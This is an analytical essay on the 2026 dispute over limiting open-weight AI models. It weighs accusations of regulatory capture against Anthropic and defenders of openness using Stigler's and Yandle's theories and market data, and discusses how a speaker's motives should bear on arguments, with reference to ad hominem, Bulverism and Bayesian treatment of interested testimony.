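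Much therefore depends on how a compulsory standard is written. If it requires controls such as user monitoring and the ability to withdraw a model, Sacks will be right. He will also be mostly right if it sets the danger limit so low that every capable model would exceed it without filters. A law could avoid the first problem by stating that developers need not recall or monitor published weights, and by requiring tests of what a determined user could do with open models. It could reduce the second by counting only marginal risk. Hassabis's plan would give open-source representatives seats on the board, where they could argue for such terms, but they would not control the board.

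Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) raises the possibility that start-ups and open-source developers would find certification much harder than the big companies would, because the big companies already have the lawyers and security staff. Open release might then become rarer even if no model failed a test. Whether the big companies want that result is a separate question.

### Do defenders of openness oppose all safety rules?

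Supporters of limits sometimes make the opposite accusation. Kahn reports Amodei's view that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to see all regulation as slowing technology down and helping big companies. The letter Microsoft published in July is the natural test of a broader version of this charge, that defenders of open weights reject safety rules altogether. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) considers the letter clearly designed to counter any government instinct to ban or limit open-weight models in the name of safety.

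The letter opposes prohibition and "premature restrictions", but not all rules. Its signatories accept that open weights carry risks and support "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against the unlawful extraction of value from closed models. They praise red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, and ask the government to invest in tools for evaluating models. But they present testing as something that openness makes possible, and do not ask for any test to be compulsory.

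Some signatories also support compulsory tests. Google signed the letter less than two weeks after Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, proposed that every frontier model should eventually have to pass a test. OpenAI also signed, and Axios reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, wants an international body that certifies companies and safety standards. The letter is worded loosely enough for companies with incompatible policies to agree to it, so signing it is poor evidence that a company opposes regulation.

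Individual defenders of openness also differ. Ng wants "good regulations to govern AI applications", such as medical devices, but objects to regulating the underlying models. Sacks comes closer to the stereotype, since he rejects approval before release and compares the proposed regulator to a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. But according to Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026), a summary of the podcast, he also argues that existing liability laws encourage companies to behave responsibly, so he accepts at least one legal check on dangerous products.

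The charge is more serious when it concerns effects. If Congress adopted all the letter's proposals and did nothing else, start-ups would get more computing power and researchers would get better tests. A company whose own tests showed that its model could help start an epidemic would still be free to publish the weights, though the signatories may well think it shouldn't be.

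## Who stands to gain, and who has been accused of arguing for gain?

A rule that costs a large company money can still leave it better off if smaller rivals find the rule harder to obey. Critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of seeking such rules and call this regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to serve an industry or firm instead of the public. People who defend open weights also have interests and face similar accusations.

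### Stigler's theory of regulation

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, wrote the paper most closely associated with the idea of regulatory capture, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that industries "as a rule" acquire regulation, and that it mainly benefits them. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the paper never uses the phrase "regulatory capture".

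Stigler starts from the premise that the state, unlike a company, can force people to do things. An industry can use that power to get a subsidy, keep out new competitors, weaken the makers of substitute products or fix prices. Keeping competitors out is often worth more than a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new companies that take a share of it. When Stigler wrote, the board that regulated American airlines had not allowed a single new long-distance carrier since its creation in 1938.

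His most detailed example is the weight limits that every American state put on trucks in the early 1930s. The railways were losing short-distance freight to trucks and wanted the limits low. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler compared the limits in 48 states and found that they were higher where farmers owned many trucks, where railway journeys were long (so trucks threatened the railways less) and where roads were good. Together these factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel ones.

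Heavy trucks damage weak roads, so the link with road quality probably reflects a public concern as well as private ones. Stigler's own example thus doesn't fully support his phrase "as a rule", which an essay in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, calls an overclaim.

Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory, offered a less absolute version of it. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises his argument that even rules that improve safety can reduce competition. Large drug companies can more easily afford to prove that a medicine is safe than small companies can, and the American banking reforms of 2010 drove many small banks out of business. If Peltzman is right, mandatory testing of AI models could both prevent disasters and help the largest developers.

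### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle wrote *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) while he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. In an earlier government job, he had reviewed costly regulations, expecting industry to want them removed, but he found that some companies were afraid he would remove them.

He explained this with the laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The two groups could support the same laws without liking each other or even speaking.

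In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle argued that social regulation lasts when both Baptists and bootleggers support it. The Baptists give politicians a reason they can defend in public, and the bootleggers provide money. He also pointed out that bootleggers care about the details of a rule. They would support a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays, but not a ban on drinking it.

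Yandle's favourite example is a 1977 American air pollution law that made new coal-fired power stations install expensive equipment to clean their smoke, even if they burned clean coal. The law pleased most environmental groups. It also pleased the producers of dirty coal, because power stations no longer had much reason to switch to cleaner fuel. Yandle therefore advises people to look for rules that prescribe a particular technology or treat newcomers more strictly than existing firms. A duty to monitor users of AI models would be suspicious on this test, because it prescribes a method that closed developers already use and open ones can't. A limit on the risk that a release may add would at least let developers decide how to meet it.

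An organisation can have both moral and financial reasons to support a regulation. Yandle describes corn growers who defended their ethanol subsidy as a way to fight global warming, which he calls wearing "Baptist costumes". Anthropic's staff could likewise sincerely fear misuse and profit from a rule against it.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied the theory to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, which has a section headed "The Baptists and Bootleggers of AI" (Andreessen, 2023). According to SiliconANGLE (2023), his Baptists are people spreading a "moral panic" about AI, and his bootleggers are those who take advantage of it. By calling the concern a "panic", Andreessen assumes that the people worried about AI are wrong, which departs from Yandle's theory, since Yandle takes no position on whether the Baptists are right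 about alcohol. Andreessen also has a financial interest in the debate because his firm invests in AI start-ups.

### Who would gain from which rules?

Developers of closed models have a reason to want limits on open models, which are taking business from them. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* notes that they stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open models. Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus for selling shares to the public warned investors that the differences between advanced models "may narrow", according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. In August, open models handled more than half of the text passing through Vercel, a platform for developers, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the money spent there.

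But a slow approval process would also hurt Anthropic, because more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old.

Cloud companies earn money from both open and closed models. They rent machines to people running open models, and Google and Amazon also own shares in Anthropic, supply its computing power and resell its products. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036.

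Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, can gain from open models if more companies buy chips to run them. The Next Web reported that in September 2026 Nvidia confirmed it was buying Hugging Face, the main site for distributing open weights, for $12.93 billion. But a cheap, efficient open model may make investors doubt that the industry needs as many chips. Commentators attributed a steep fall in Nvidia's shares on 27 January 2025 to DeepSeek's release of R1 a week earlier (Björkegren, 2026, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*).

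Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column hostile to Anthropic, identifies Meta as the competitor with the most to lose from limits. It also says that the investors Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz have put money into both Anthropic and AI safety groups. For Chinese developers, the main threats include the measures Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on 30 November. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he wants to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, stop people there from using foreign data centres remotely, and act against distillation.

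The table shows which rules would help or hurt each party. The sources describe the parties' interests, but most of the effects are inferred from those interests.

| Party | Rules that would help | Rules that would hurt | Source for the interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed developers | Limits on capable open models, which would reduce price competition | Slow approval of new models. OpenAI and Google also publish some weights, so release limits could restrict them too | Axios; TechCentral.ie |
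| Nvidia | Freedom to release weights, if it brings in more chip buyers | Limits on chip exports; limits that leave Hugging Face with fewer models to host | Björkegren; The Next Web |
| Cloud hosts | Freedom to release, which brings in customers. Limits could also help those that own shares in closed developers | A ban on hosting Chinese models | Hindustan Times; TechCentral.ie |
| Start-ups and their investors | Freedom to use open models; exemptions for small developers | Expensive audits; bans on cheap foreign models. An investor in a closed developer could gain from the same bans | Axios; Townhall |
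| Meta | Freedom to release; a ban on its Chinese rivals | A limit on releases by large American companies | Townhall |
| Chinese developers | Limits that apply only to American open models | Bans on their models; chip controls; measures against distillation | InfoCom |
| Researchers | Freedom to release; guaranteed access to withheld models | A ban on Chinese open models, unless they could get equally good ones elsewhere | Axios |
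| AI safety groups and their funders | Mandatory testing, which would give some groups work. Funders with Anthropic shares could gain from limits on its rivals | A pause or heavy liability, which could reduce the value of those shares | Townhall |

Commercial interest doesn't always predict what a company will support. OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products, but Axios reports that they backed different versions of an AI safety bill in Massachusetts. Anthropic's version would have required independent tests every six months and let the state attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. OpenAI's version had neither provision. OpenAI also didn't accept Chinese progress as an argument against openness, so a headline claiming that the two companies had united against open models was too strong.

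### Do market prices show who gains?

If investors expected open models to hurt particular companies, those companies' share prices should fall when developers release such models. Björkegren, an economist at Columbia University, studied market movements around the release of 23 open and 24 closed models from late 2022 to 2025.

His main results are about US government bonds. He followed their yields, the annual return investors receive, from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it. Relative to their trend, yields on 30-year bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points around closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so a fall of 15 would lower a yield from 4.25% to 4.10%. The difference between open and closed releases was 27 to 30 basis points, which chance alone would rarely produce. The rise around open releases is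 less certain, because in some of his checks he could not clearly distinguish it from the trend.

Bond yields depend on what investors expect for growth, inflation and borrowing in the whole economy, so they are weak evidence of which companies gain. As one of many possible explanations, Björkegren suggests that open models lead many firms to borrow to build their own AI systems, which would be good for chip sellers. Something else may also have moved markets on the days when developers released models.

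Björkegren's data on share prices are more relevant but too noisy to answer the question. In 2023 and 2024, shares in Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon all did worse around open releases than around closed ones. When he included later releases, Google and Amazon did slightly better around the open ones, and many of the differences were not statistically significant. Meta's result is odd because it published some of the open models itself. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares at the time, so the study can't show whether investors expected open models to hurt them. Björkegren discloses that he is an advising fellow at Microsoft's AI Economy Institute.

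### Accusations of capture from 2023 to 2025

In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that people calling for AI regulation wanted "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety". He argued that regulating AI for existential risk made no sense when no system could learn as well as a cat, and compared it to regulating jet airlines before they had been invented. Gizmodo drew attention to his employer with the headline *Meta’s Chief AI Guy Says Don’t Regulate Us*. Meta had published the weights of Llama 2 three months earlier, so it had much to lose from limits on release. Gizmodo saw the remark as an attack on people such as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, but Hinton had left Google that May, so commercial gain is an unlikely explanation for his views.

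In May 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said on the podcast he co-hosts that Anthropic took legitimate concerns and publicised the most sensational version of them. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring article, quotes him as saying there was "an agenda here that people should be concerned about". He accepted that some of the risks were worth worrying about.

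On 14 October 2025, Sacks replied to a post by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writing that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups. California had adopted SB 53 with Anthropic's support a few weeks earlier. That law did not restrict open release, so the accusation was more about the burden on start-ups than about open weights.

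LeCun made the connection to open weights a month later. Anthropic had reported that attackers had used AI to run a large espionage operation with almost no human help, and Senator Chris Murphy responded by calling for tougher regulation. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten people into adopting rules that would shut out open-source competitors.

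The attackers had used Claude, a closed model made by Anthropic, so the case was poor evidence for limiting open models in particular. But publicising the misuse of its own product was also an awkward way for Anthropic to promote closed models. It could still have hoped to gain from the fear, because only closed developers can cut off attackers' access to their models.

### Amodei's reply and the critics' answer

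The dispute grew in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker appeared on Sacks's podcast. Baker said people he trusted, whom he didn't name, had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". An Anthropic executive called this "complete and utter nonsense". According to Kahn, Sacks noted that Amodei himself had not directly addressed the claim.

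Sacks also repeated his accusation of regulatory capture. According to Freedom Bunker, he said that the proposed testing body was a government regulator disguised as an industry one, and "just a repackaging of what Dario has always wanted". He expected models to wait in long queues for approval while China moved ahead.

Amodei replied on X that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He wrote that many of the rules Anthropic had supported exempted companies with revenue or training costs below a certain level, and that others covered only the most advanced models. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power because it needs so much computing power, but thought open models only partly solved this, since they need computing power too.

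The exemptions weaken part of the accusation, but testing could still burden smaller companies above the threshold more than Anthropic. If testing cost $5 million a year, it would take 1% of the revenue of a company just above the $500 million threshold in Anthropic's June framework, but only about 0.015% of Anthropic's, judging by its revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Most companies could survive paying 1% of their revenue, though, so the cost of testing would probably matter less than delay or a failed test.

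The exemptions would also be less help to the many start-ups that use open models but don't develop them. A start-up that builds its product on a Meta model would be exempt from testing, but it would still lose access to Meta's next model if that model failed the test and Meta had to keep the weights private.

Sacks answered that a regulator would create queues and hold the United States back regardless of any exemptions. He wrote that Amodei considers frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while he and his allies consider it "too powerful to centralize". The queues are a real objection to the policy, but they are weak evidence that Anthropic is seeking regulatory capture, because Anthropic depends heavily on selling new models and would have to wait too. Queues could still benefit a leading company if they also delayed its challengers and it had better products on sale in the meantime.

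Kahn admits that restaurant chains cope with regulation more easily than family businesses do. But San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them, so he doesn't think safety rules have to destroy competition.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down together. Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead", since they led the field and didn't need anyone's permission. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told them to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic". He argued that they could face enormous legal claims if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack, and that customers already preferred reliable models. If they demanded regulation instead of slowing down, he would treat it as "another bid for regulatory capture".

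This is a fair challenge, although a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but would take the other steps only if the whole industry did. A month later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) announced further steps that Anthropic was taking without waiting for a law. The company postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. According to InfoCom, it also planned to wait 14 days before using a new advanced model to help improve future ones, though Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

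Amodei also proposed that AI companies remain liable for the harm they cause even if they follow the new rules. This addressed a complaint in Townhall about his September essay, which didn't mention product liability. Liability would cost a large company more as its products spread, whereas an audit costs about the same for a company of any size.

In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026), who builds AI infrastructure, accepts that Amodei is sincere but wants him to prove it in a different way. He asks Amodei to support a law requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. He thinks this would slow the AI race. It would hurt Anthropic, which would have to give away each model on the day it went on sale. But anyone who believes published weights could help someone start an epidemic would have to oppose the law, even if they cared little about profit. The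 law would also benefit people who build services on other companies' models.

### Philanthropic money and research on biological risk

Some critics accuse the funders of AI safety work of arguing for gain. 1a3orn, who audited the biology citations, complained that the foundation Open Philanthropy had funded much of the research on biological risk. Dustin Moskovitz is the foundation's main donor and was an early investor in Anthropic.

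Money can influence a field even if every researcher in it is honest. A foundation that worries about engineered viruses will pay people to look for ways chatbots could help make them. It is less likely to pay for a study of whether the danger is exaggerated, or to hire people who already think so. Readers then see many papers about possible dangers and few about the obstacles. The funder's worry can produce this imbalance without any expectation of profit, so the accusation that the research is slanted doesn't depend on anyone owning Anthropic shares.

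Recent critics do make the financial accusation. Townhall argues that Anthropic's owners also pay for the movement that wants it regulated, and that a new AI agency would take advice from groups they fund. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) goes further, claiming that Anthropic and its circle directly control every institution the proposed regulation would rely on, and cites investors, Amodei's wife and a former roommate in support. Both are opinion pieces, and a financial or personal connection is not the same as control.

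Some of the connections are also very weak. Townhall points out that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September and warned that the industry was "gambling with our lives", had received a scholarship from Moskovitz's foundation in 2022. The scholarship is little reason to think he was helping Anthropic four years later, when he was publicly attacking the industry it leads.

The concern about evaluators is more serious because evaluators would have power over Anthropic's competitors. Sacks says METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, is "intertwined" with Anthropic's investors and staff. Amodei's November proposal would let government agencies or licensed outside organisations do the testing. Congress could reduce the problem by refusing licences to evaluators with financial ties to any developer, though experienced people without such ties may be hard to find.

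### Accusations against defenders of open weights

Companies and investors that defend open release also stand to profit from it. Clem Delangue's company, Hugging Face, for example, depends on open models.

The argument against Nvidia is that it wants as many customers as possible. If a few closed developers served everyone, they could bargain over the price of chips or design their own. Open models let thousands of other companies become buyers, and Björkegren notes that some may build their own computing clusters. But Nvidia also earns a lot from closed developers. Hindustan Times reports, for example, that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business up to $120.5 billion for computing power that runs on Nvidia chips. Nvidia's clearest interest is in selling more chips to everyone, so it has reason to oppose any rules that slow the industry, including rules that apply only to closed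 models.

Microsoft sells cloud computing, and the open letter it published in July asks for public money to give start-ups and researchers more computing power. If the government paid for this, companies like Microsoft could expect some of the business. That doesn't make the request a bad one, since universities do need the computing power.

Investors in start-ups benefit when the models those start-ups use are cheap. Björkegren cites two studies that found open models cost 70% to 90% less than equally capable closed ones. This gives Andreessen a financial reason to oppose limits, and Sacks is a venture capitalist too. But an investor may also own shares in closed developers, so no one can know which rules would benefit them without seeing everything they own.

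Meta can afford to give models away because it makes its money from advertising. Townhall puts Meta's profit last year at more than $60 billion. Free models push down the prices that OpenAI and Anthropic can charge, and neither has an advertising business of that size to make up for the lost revenue. Publishing weights can therefore be a way to weaken competitors as well as to help researchers.

A more serious accusation is that companies publish weights to make later regulation pointless. Nobody can recall a published model, so a developer that fears a future limit has a reason to release its model before the limit takes effect. It can then argue that a ban would be futile because everyone already has the weights. The strategy would work even if the company never mentioned regulation, which makes the accusation hard to prove or disprove.

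Meta's early releases don't fit well with the accusation that it released weights to put its models beyond regulation. As Björkegren recounts, Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model in February 2023 only to researchers and officials who applied for them. Someone leaked the weights a week later, and Meta at first tried to get the copies taken down, which it would have had no reason to do if it were trying to escape regulation. It published Llama 2 openly that July. By then the leak had shown how quickly other developers would build on a free model, so Meta had an ordinary commercial reason to release the next one.

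## When does a speaker's motive bear on whether the argument is right?

Even if critics could prove that Meta published Llama 2 only to hurt OpenAI, that would not show whether open models help defenders more than attackers. A speaker's motive can matter when others can't check the evidence themselves. If Meta had said that its own secret tests showed Llama 2 to be harmless, anyone deciding whether to believe it would want to know what Meta stood to gain.

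### Four things the charge can mean

A person who says "they're only saying that because they profit from it" could be making any of four charges.

| Charge | What it implies about the speaker | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict of interest | The speaker could gain if people accept the claim, but may still be honest and right | Shares, contracts, customers or a salary |
| Motivated reasoning | The speaker believes the claim, partly because of wanting it to be true | Signs that the speaker judges welcome and unwelcome evidence by different standards |
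| Selective emphasis | The speaker's statements may all be true, but leave out facts that point the other way | The missing facts, and a reason to think the speaker knew them |
| Bad faith | The speaker does not believe the reasons they give | Private statements or conduct that contradict the public ones |

Conflicts of interest are often easy to document and bad faith rarely is, so critics tend to prove a conflict of interest and write as if they had proved bad faith. An investor who owns shares in Anthropic could gain from limits on its rivals, but he may still believe in the dangers he talks about.

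A campaigner with nothing to gain may still emphasise evidence selectively, leaving out awkward results because the cause seems urgent. People with an obvious interest also sometimes accuse others of selective emphasis. *Alcohol industry involvement in science*, a review of alcohol researchers' views, describes how the Portman Group, an industry organisation, tried to pay five academics large fees for anonymous critiques of a World Health Organization summary of the evidence on alcohol policy. The group's director complained that the summary cited research selectively, while admitting to being "far from an expert". Anonymity would have stopped readers from discounting the critiques. But the complaint could still have been correct, and readers could check it by comparing the summary with the research it left out.

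### How people reach the conclusions they want

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, reviewed psychological experiments on how wishes affect reasoning. She distinguished wanting an accurate answer from wanting a particular one, and argued that people who want a particular answer still try to be rational. They look for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, but they search their memories mainly for facts and rules that support what they want to believe. They don't notice this bias, so they keep an "illusion of objectivity". If they can't find a decent justification, they usually give up the conclusion.

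In a 1979 experiment that Kunda discusses, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and one finding that it did not. Each group was more critical of the methods in the study it disagreed with, objecting to things like small samples and missing controls. Both groups ended up with more extreme views.

Kunda acknowledges another explanation for this result, which is that a study that contradicts everything a person believes may look less plausible to them, whatever they would like to be true. She tried to separate the two explanations by having people read an article that said caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the risks as serious. Men showed no such difference, although they presumably had similar beliefs about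 caffeine beforehand. The women's reactions therefore seem to have depended on how much they had to lose if the article was right.

The same uncertainty affects claims about people who work in AI. An engineer at Anthropic may fear open weights because her salary depends on closed models, or she may have joined the company because she already feared them, and knowing where she works isn't enough to tell which.

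Careful work can also involve motivated reasoning. In a later caffeine experiment, readers with a reason to reject a study rated its methods as less sound than other readers did, but they still recognised which parts were strongest. A company could likewise write a competent report on a rival's model but judge that model more harshly than its own. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Dan Kahan says researchers have found the same tendency in expert scientists, and warns that people may notice it only in those who disagree with them.

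### Ad hominem, the genetic fallacy and Bulverism

An ad hominem argument attacks the person who makes a claim instead of the claim. *Toward an experimental account of argumentation* (Lillo-Unglaube, Canales-Johnson and colleagues, 2014) describes a circumstantial variant, which casts suspicion on the speaker's motives. "Nvidia defends open models because it sells chips" is an example. The remark may be true, but it is a fallacy to conclude from it that Nvidia is wrong.

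The genetic fallacy is the broader mistake of judging a belief by its origin, even without accusing anyone of anything. Someone who rejects capability thresholds because the idea spread through groups with the same funder commits this fallacy.

In the 1940s the writer C. S. Lewis coined the word "Bulverism" for explaining why someone is wrong before showing that he is. Worldview Bulletin reproduces his story about its imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. Bulver, aged five, heard his father say that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, which is true and can be checked with a ruler. His mother replied, "Oh you say that because you are a man," and Bulver concluded that he never needed to refute anyone.

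Lewis accepted looking for the psychological causes of an error, but in a passage quoted by Futility Closet (2023), he recommends first finding out which arguments fail. He also noticed that Bulverism flatters the person who uses it. According to a reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), he wrote that it tries to show that "the other man has causes and not reasons", while we have reasons.

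Closed developers, chip makers, investors and safety groups all have something to gain in the debate over open weights, so both sides can use Bulverism, which means attacking a speaker's motive instead of showing that the argument is wrong. If a speaker's interest were enough to refute an argument, it would refute nearly every argument in this debate, including the accusation of regulatory capture when an investor in start-ups makes it.

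According to Oaksford and Hahn's *Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?* (2013), the philosopher Douglas Walton thought personal attacks could be legitimate, and that their proper use was to criticise an argument by attacking the credibility of the person making it. Whether an attack is a fallacy depends on the kind of discussion and the stage it has reached. For instance, it is fair to question a speaker's credentials after the speaker has relied on them. Lillo-Unglaube and colleagues give the example of a divorce lawyer who predicts a criminal's sentence and says, "As a lawyer I know these things." A friend may fairly reply that the lawyer doesn't practise criminal law. If the lawyer had cited the sentencing rules instead, the friend would have had to examine the rules.

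When a company asks people to trust its experts, they can reasonably ask who pays those experts. The answer may give them reason to trust the company less, but it doesn't weaken any argument that holds up without that trust.

### Testimony and argument

Lewis's advice to work through the sum applies only when we can see the figures. Often we can't, and have to decide whether to take somebody's word for them. We are then relying on testimony, and the speaker's reliability is part of the evidence for it. Lander University's *Introduction to Logic* likewise treats a witness's character as relevant to their testimony. An argument, by contrast, has premises that other people can check, and if those premises are true and support the conclusion, it doesn't matter who put them forward.

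Readers had to take Anthropic's word for the result of its unpublished 2023 tests for biological risk, so it was reasonable to consider what the company might gain from that result. With its 2026 tests of GLM-5.3, other testers could examine the model themselves. Once people with different interests have repeated a test and got the same result, the first tester's motives hardly matter.

How much of an argument counts as testimony also depends on the listener. A legislator cannot run a hacking test on GLM-5.3, so she has to take even published test results partly on trust. She can still ask whether anyone with a different interest has confirmed them.

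Knowing a speaker's motive is less useful when readers can check every premise, but it still helps. A speaker may use only true premises and leave out the one that would change the conclusion. Checking each statement won't reveal the omission, but readers who know the speaker's interests can guess what kind of fact might be missing and look for it. If a rich company with billions at stake can produce only a weak argument for its position, there may not be a stronger one.

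### How much is an interested party's word worth?

Traditional ways of judging arguments ignore the reliability of the source, as Hahn, Harris and Corner, in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, point out. They use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, to take it into account. For a statement, one form of the rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(says it | true) / P(says it | false)

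The prior odds are the odds the listener gives the claim before hearing the speaker make it, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. P(says it | true) is the probability that this speaker would make the claim if it were true, and P(says it | false) is the probability that they would make it if it were false.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a new open model could help a novice make a virus. A neutral expert would say it could 80% of the time if that were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Hearing the expert say so moves the listener's odds from even to 4 to 1 (0.8 divided by 0.2), which is a belief of 80%.

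Now suppose the speaker is a company that sells closed models. The company would make the claim 95% of the time if the claim were true and 90% of the time if it were false. Dividing 0.95 by 0.9 gives about 1.06, so the listener's belief rises only to about 51%.

Anthropic's interest in selling closed models makes its claim that a model is dangerous almost uninformative, but it doesn't make the claim false. The claim would be evidence that the model is safe only if Anthropic were more likely to make it about a safe model than about a dangerous one, and wanting to sell closed models doesn't have that effect. So a person who gives Anthropic's word no weight should keep the belief they already had, rather than conclude that the model is safe.

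A statement against the speaker's interest can be very informative. Suppose the same company announces that a rival's open model is safe to publish. It might say this 20% of the time if the model were safe, since it would usually prefer to keep quiet, and only 2% of the time if the model were unsafe.

| Speaker | Chance of saying it if true | Chance of saying it if false | Ratio | Belief after starting at 50% |
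|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral expert | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 80% |
| Company speaking for its interest | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.06 | 51% |
| Company speaking against its interest | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10 | 91% |

All these probabilities are invented, and real statements against interest are rarely this clear. Z.ai, for example, lost two weeks of downloads by delaying publication of GLM-5.3, but the delay also advertised how good the model was at hacking.

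By the same calculation, a long list of signatures may be weak evidence. If every signatory were like the company in the second row, it would take 26 of them, speaking independently, to count for as much as one neutral expert. Companies that sign a joint letter do not speak independently, so even a much longer list could count for less than one such expert. This applies only to the letter as testimony, since its arguments need the same checking whether one company or 270 signed it.

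An attack on a speaker's reliability should also matter less to people who have other evidence. In one of Oaksford and Hahn's calculations, a listener with no opinion about an investment trusts the person recommending it and becomes 99.5% confident in it. After learning that this person is a sociopath, the listener gives them only an even chance of being reliable, and confidence falls to 75%. Another listener, already 80% sure that she should give up smoking, becomes 99.9% sure after talking to her doctor. When she learns that the doctor smokes, her confidence falls only to 92%. Similarly, accusing a company of self-interest should greatly weaken its claims about unpublished tests but barely affect its claim that nobody can recall published weights.

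### How people respond to attacks on the speaker

In *Because Hitler did it!*, Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012) tested whether people weigh ad hominem arguments as they should under Bayes' theorem, using the argument that something must be bad because Hitler supported it. In two experiments, they used participants' own stated probabilities to calculate how convincing each person ought to find the argument. In a third, they told participants how often the relevant events occurred. Participants' ratings were close to the calculated values.

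That is encouraging, but it shows only that people's conclusions fit the probabilities they start from. Someone who wrongly believes that Anthropic exaggerates every danger could follow the rule perfectly and still discount a true warning.

Oaksford and Hahn asked 32 psychology students to read 16 short dialogues. In one, a person has heard a man argue that Ford cars drive better, and a friend objects that the man "doesn't know the first thing about cars". Across the dialogues, average belief in the claim fell from 0.50 before the attack to 0.37 after. The study was small, with only one example of each type of attack, but a Bayesian model fitted the results well.

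Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, compared attacks on scientists with attacks on their research. They showed 439 students and 199 other adults invented or unfamiliar scientific claims, such as that a chemical in a foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. Participants then read information discrediting the research or the researcher, for example that he had been a paid consultant to the powder's manufacturer for over eight years. The table gives the average fall in support for the claim on a six-point scale.

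| What participants learned | Students | Other adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a serious flaw | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The scientist had fabricated data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The scientist had a conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Other researchers thought the scientist sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The differences between the first three rows were not statistically significant, and neither was the effect of a reputation for sloppiness. Participants could not see the data, so they had good reason to trust a paid consultant less. But a paid consultant's study still contains evidence that others can examine, while a fabricated one does not. People who react equally to both give too much weight to the fee or too little to the fraud. The result also suggests why people in policy disputes are so tempted to make accusations about money, which take much less work than finding a flaw in the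 research and can be just as persuasive.

People may be worse at noticing the interests of critics. In three experiments reported in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025), participants read short news articles in which one person disputed a scientist's claim. Some of these critics had a conflict of interest, such as a job with a maker of weight-loss pills. The conflict affected how much 105 students believed the original claim, but made little difference to 110 people recruited online or to 105 members of the Australian public. The articles mentioned the critic's employer without pointing out the conflict, so many readers may have missed it. A reader could also overlook the investments of someone who accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture.

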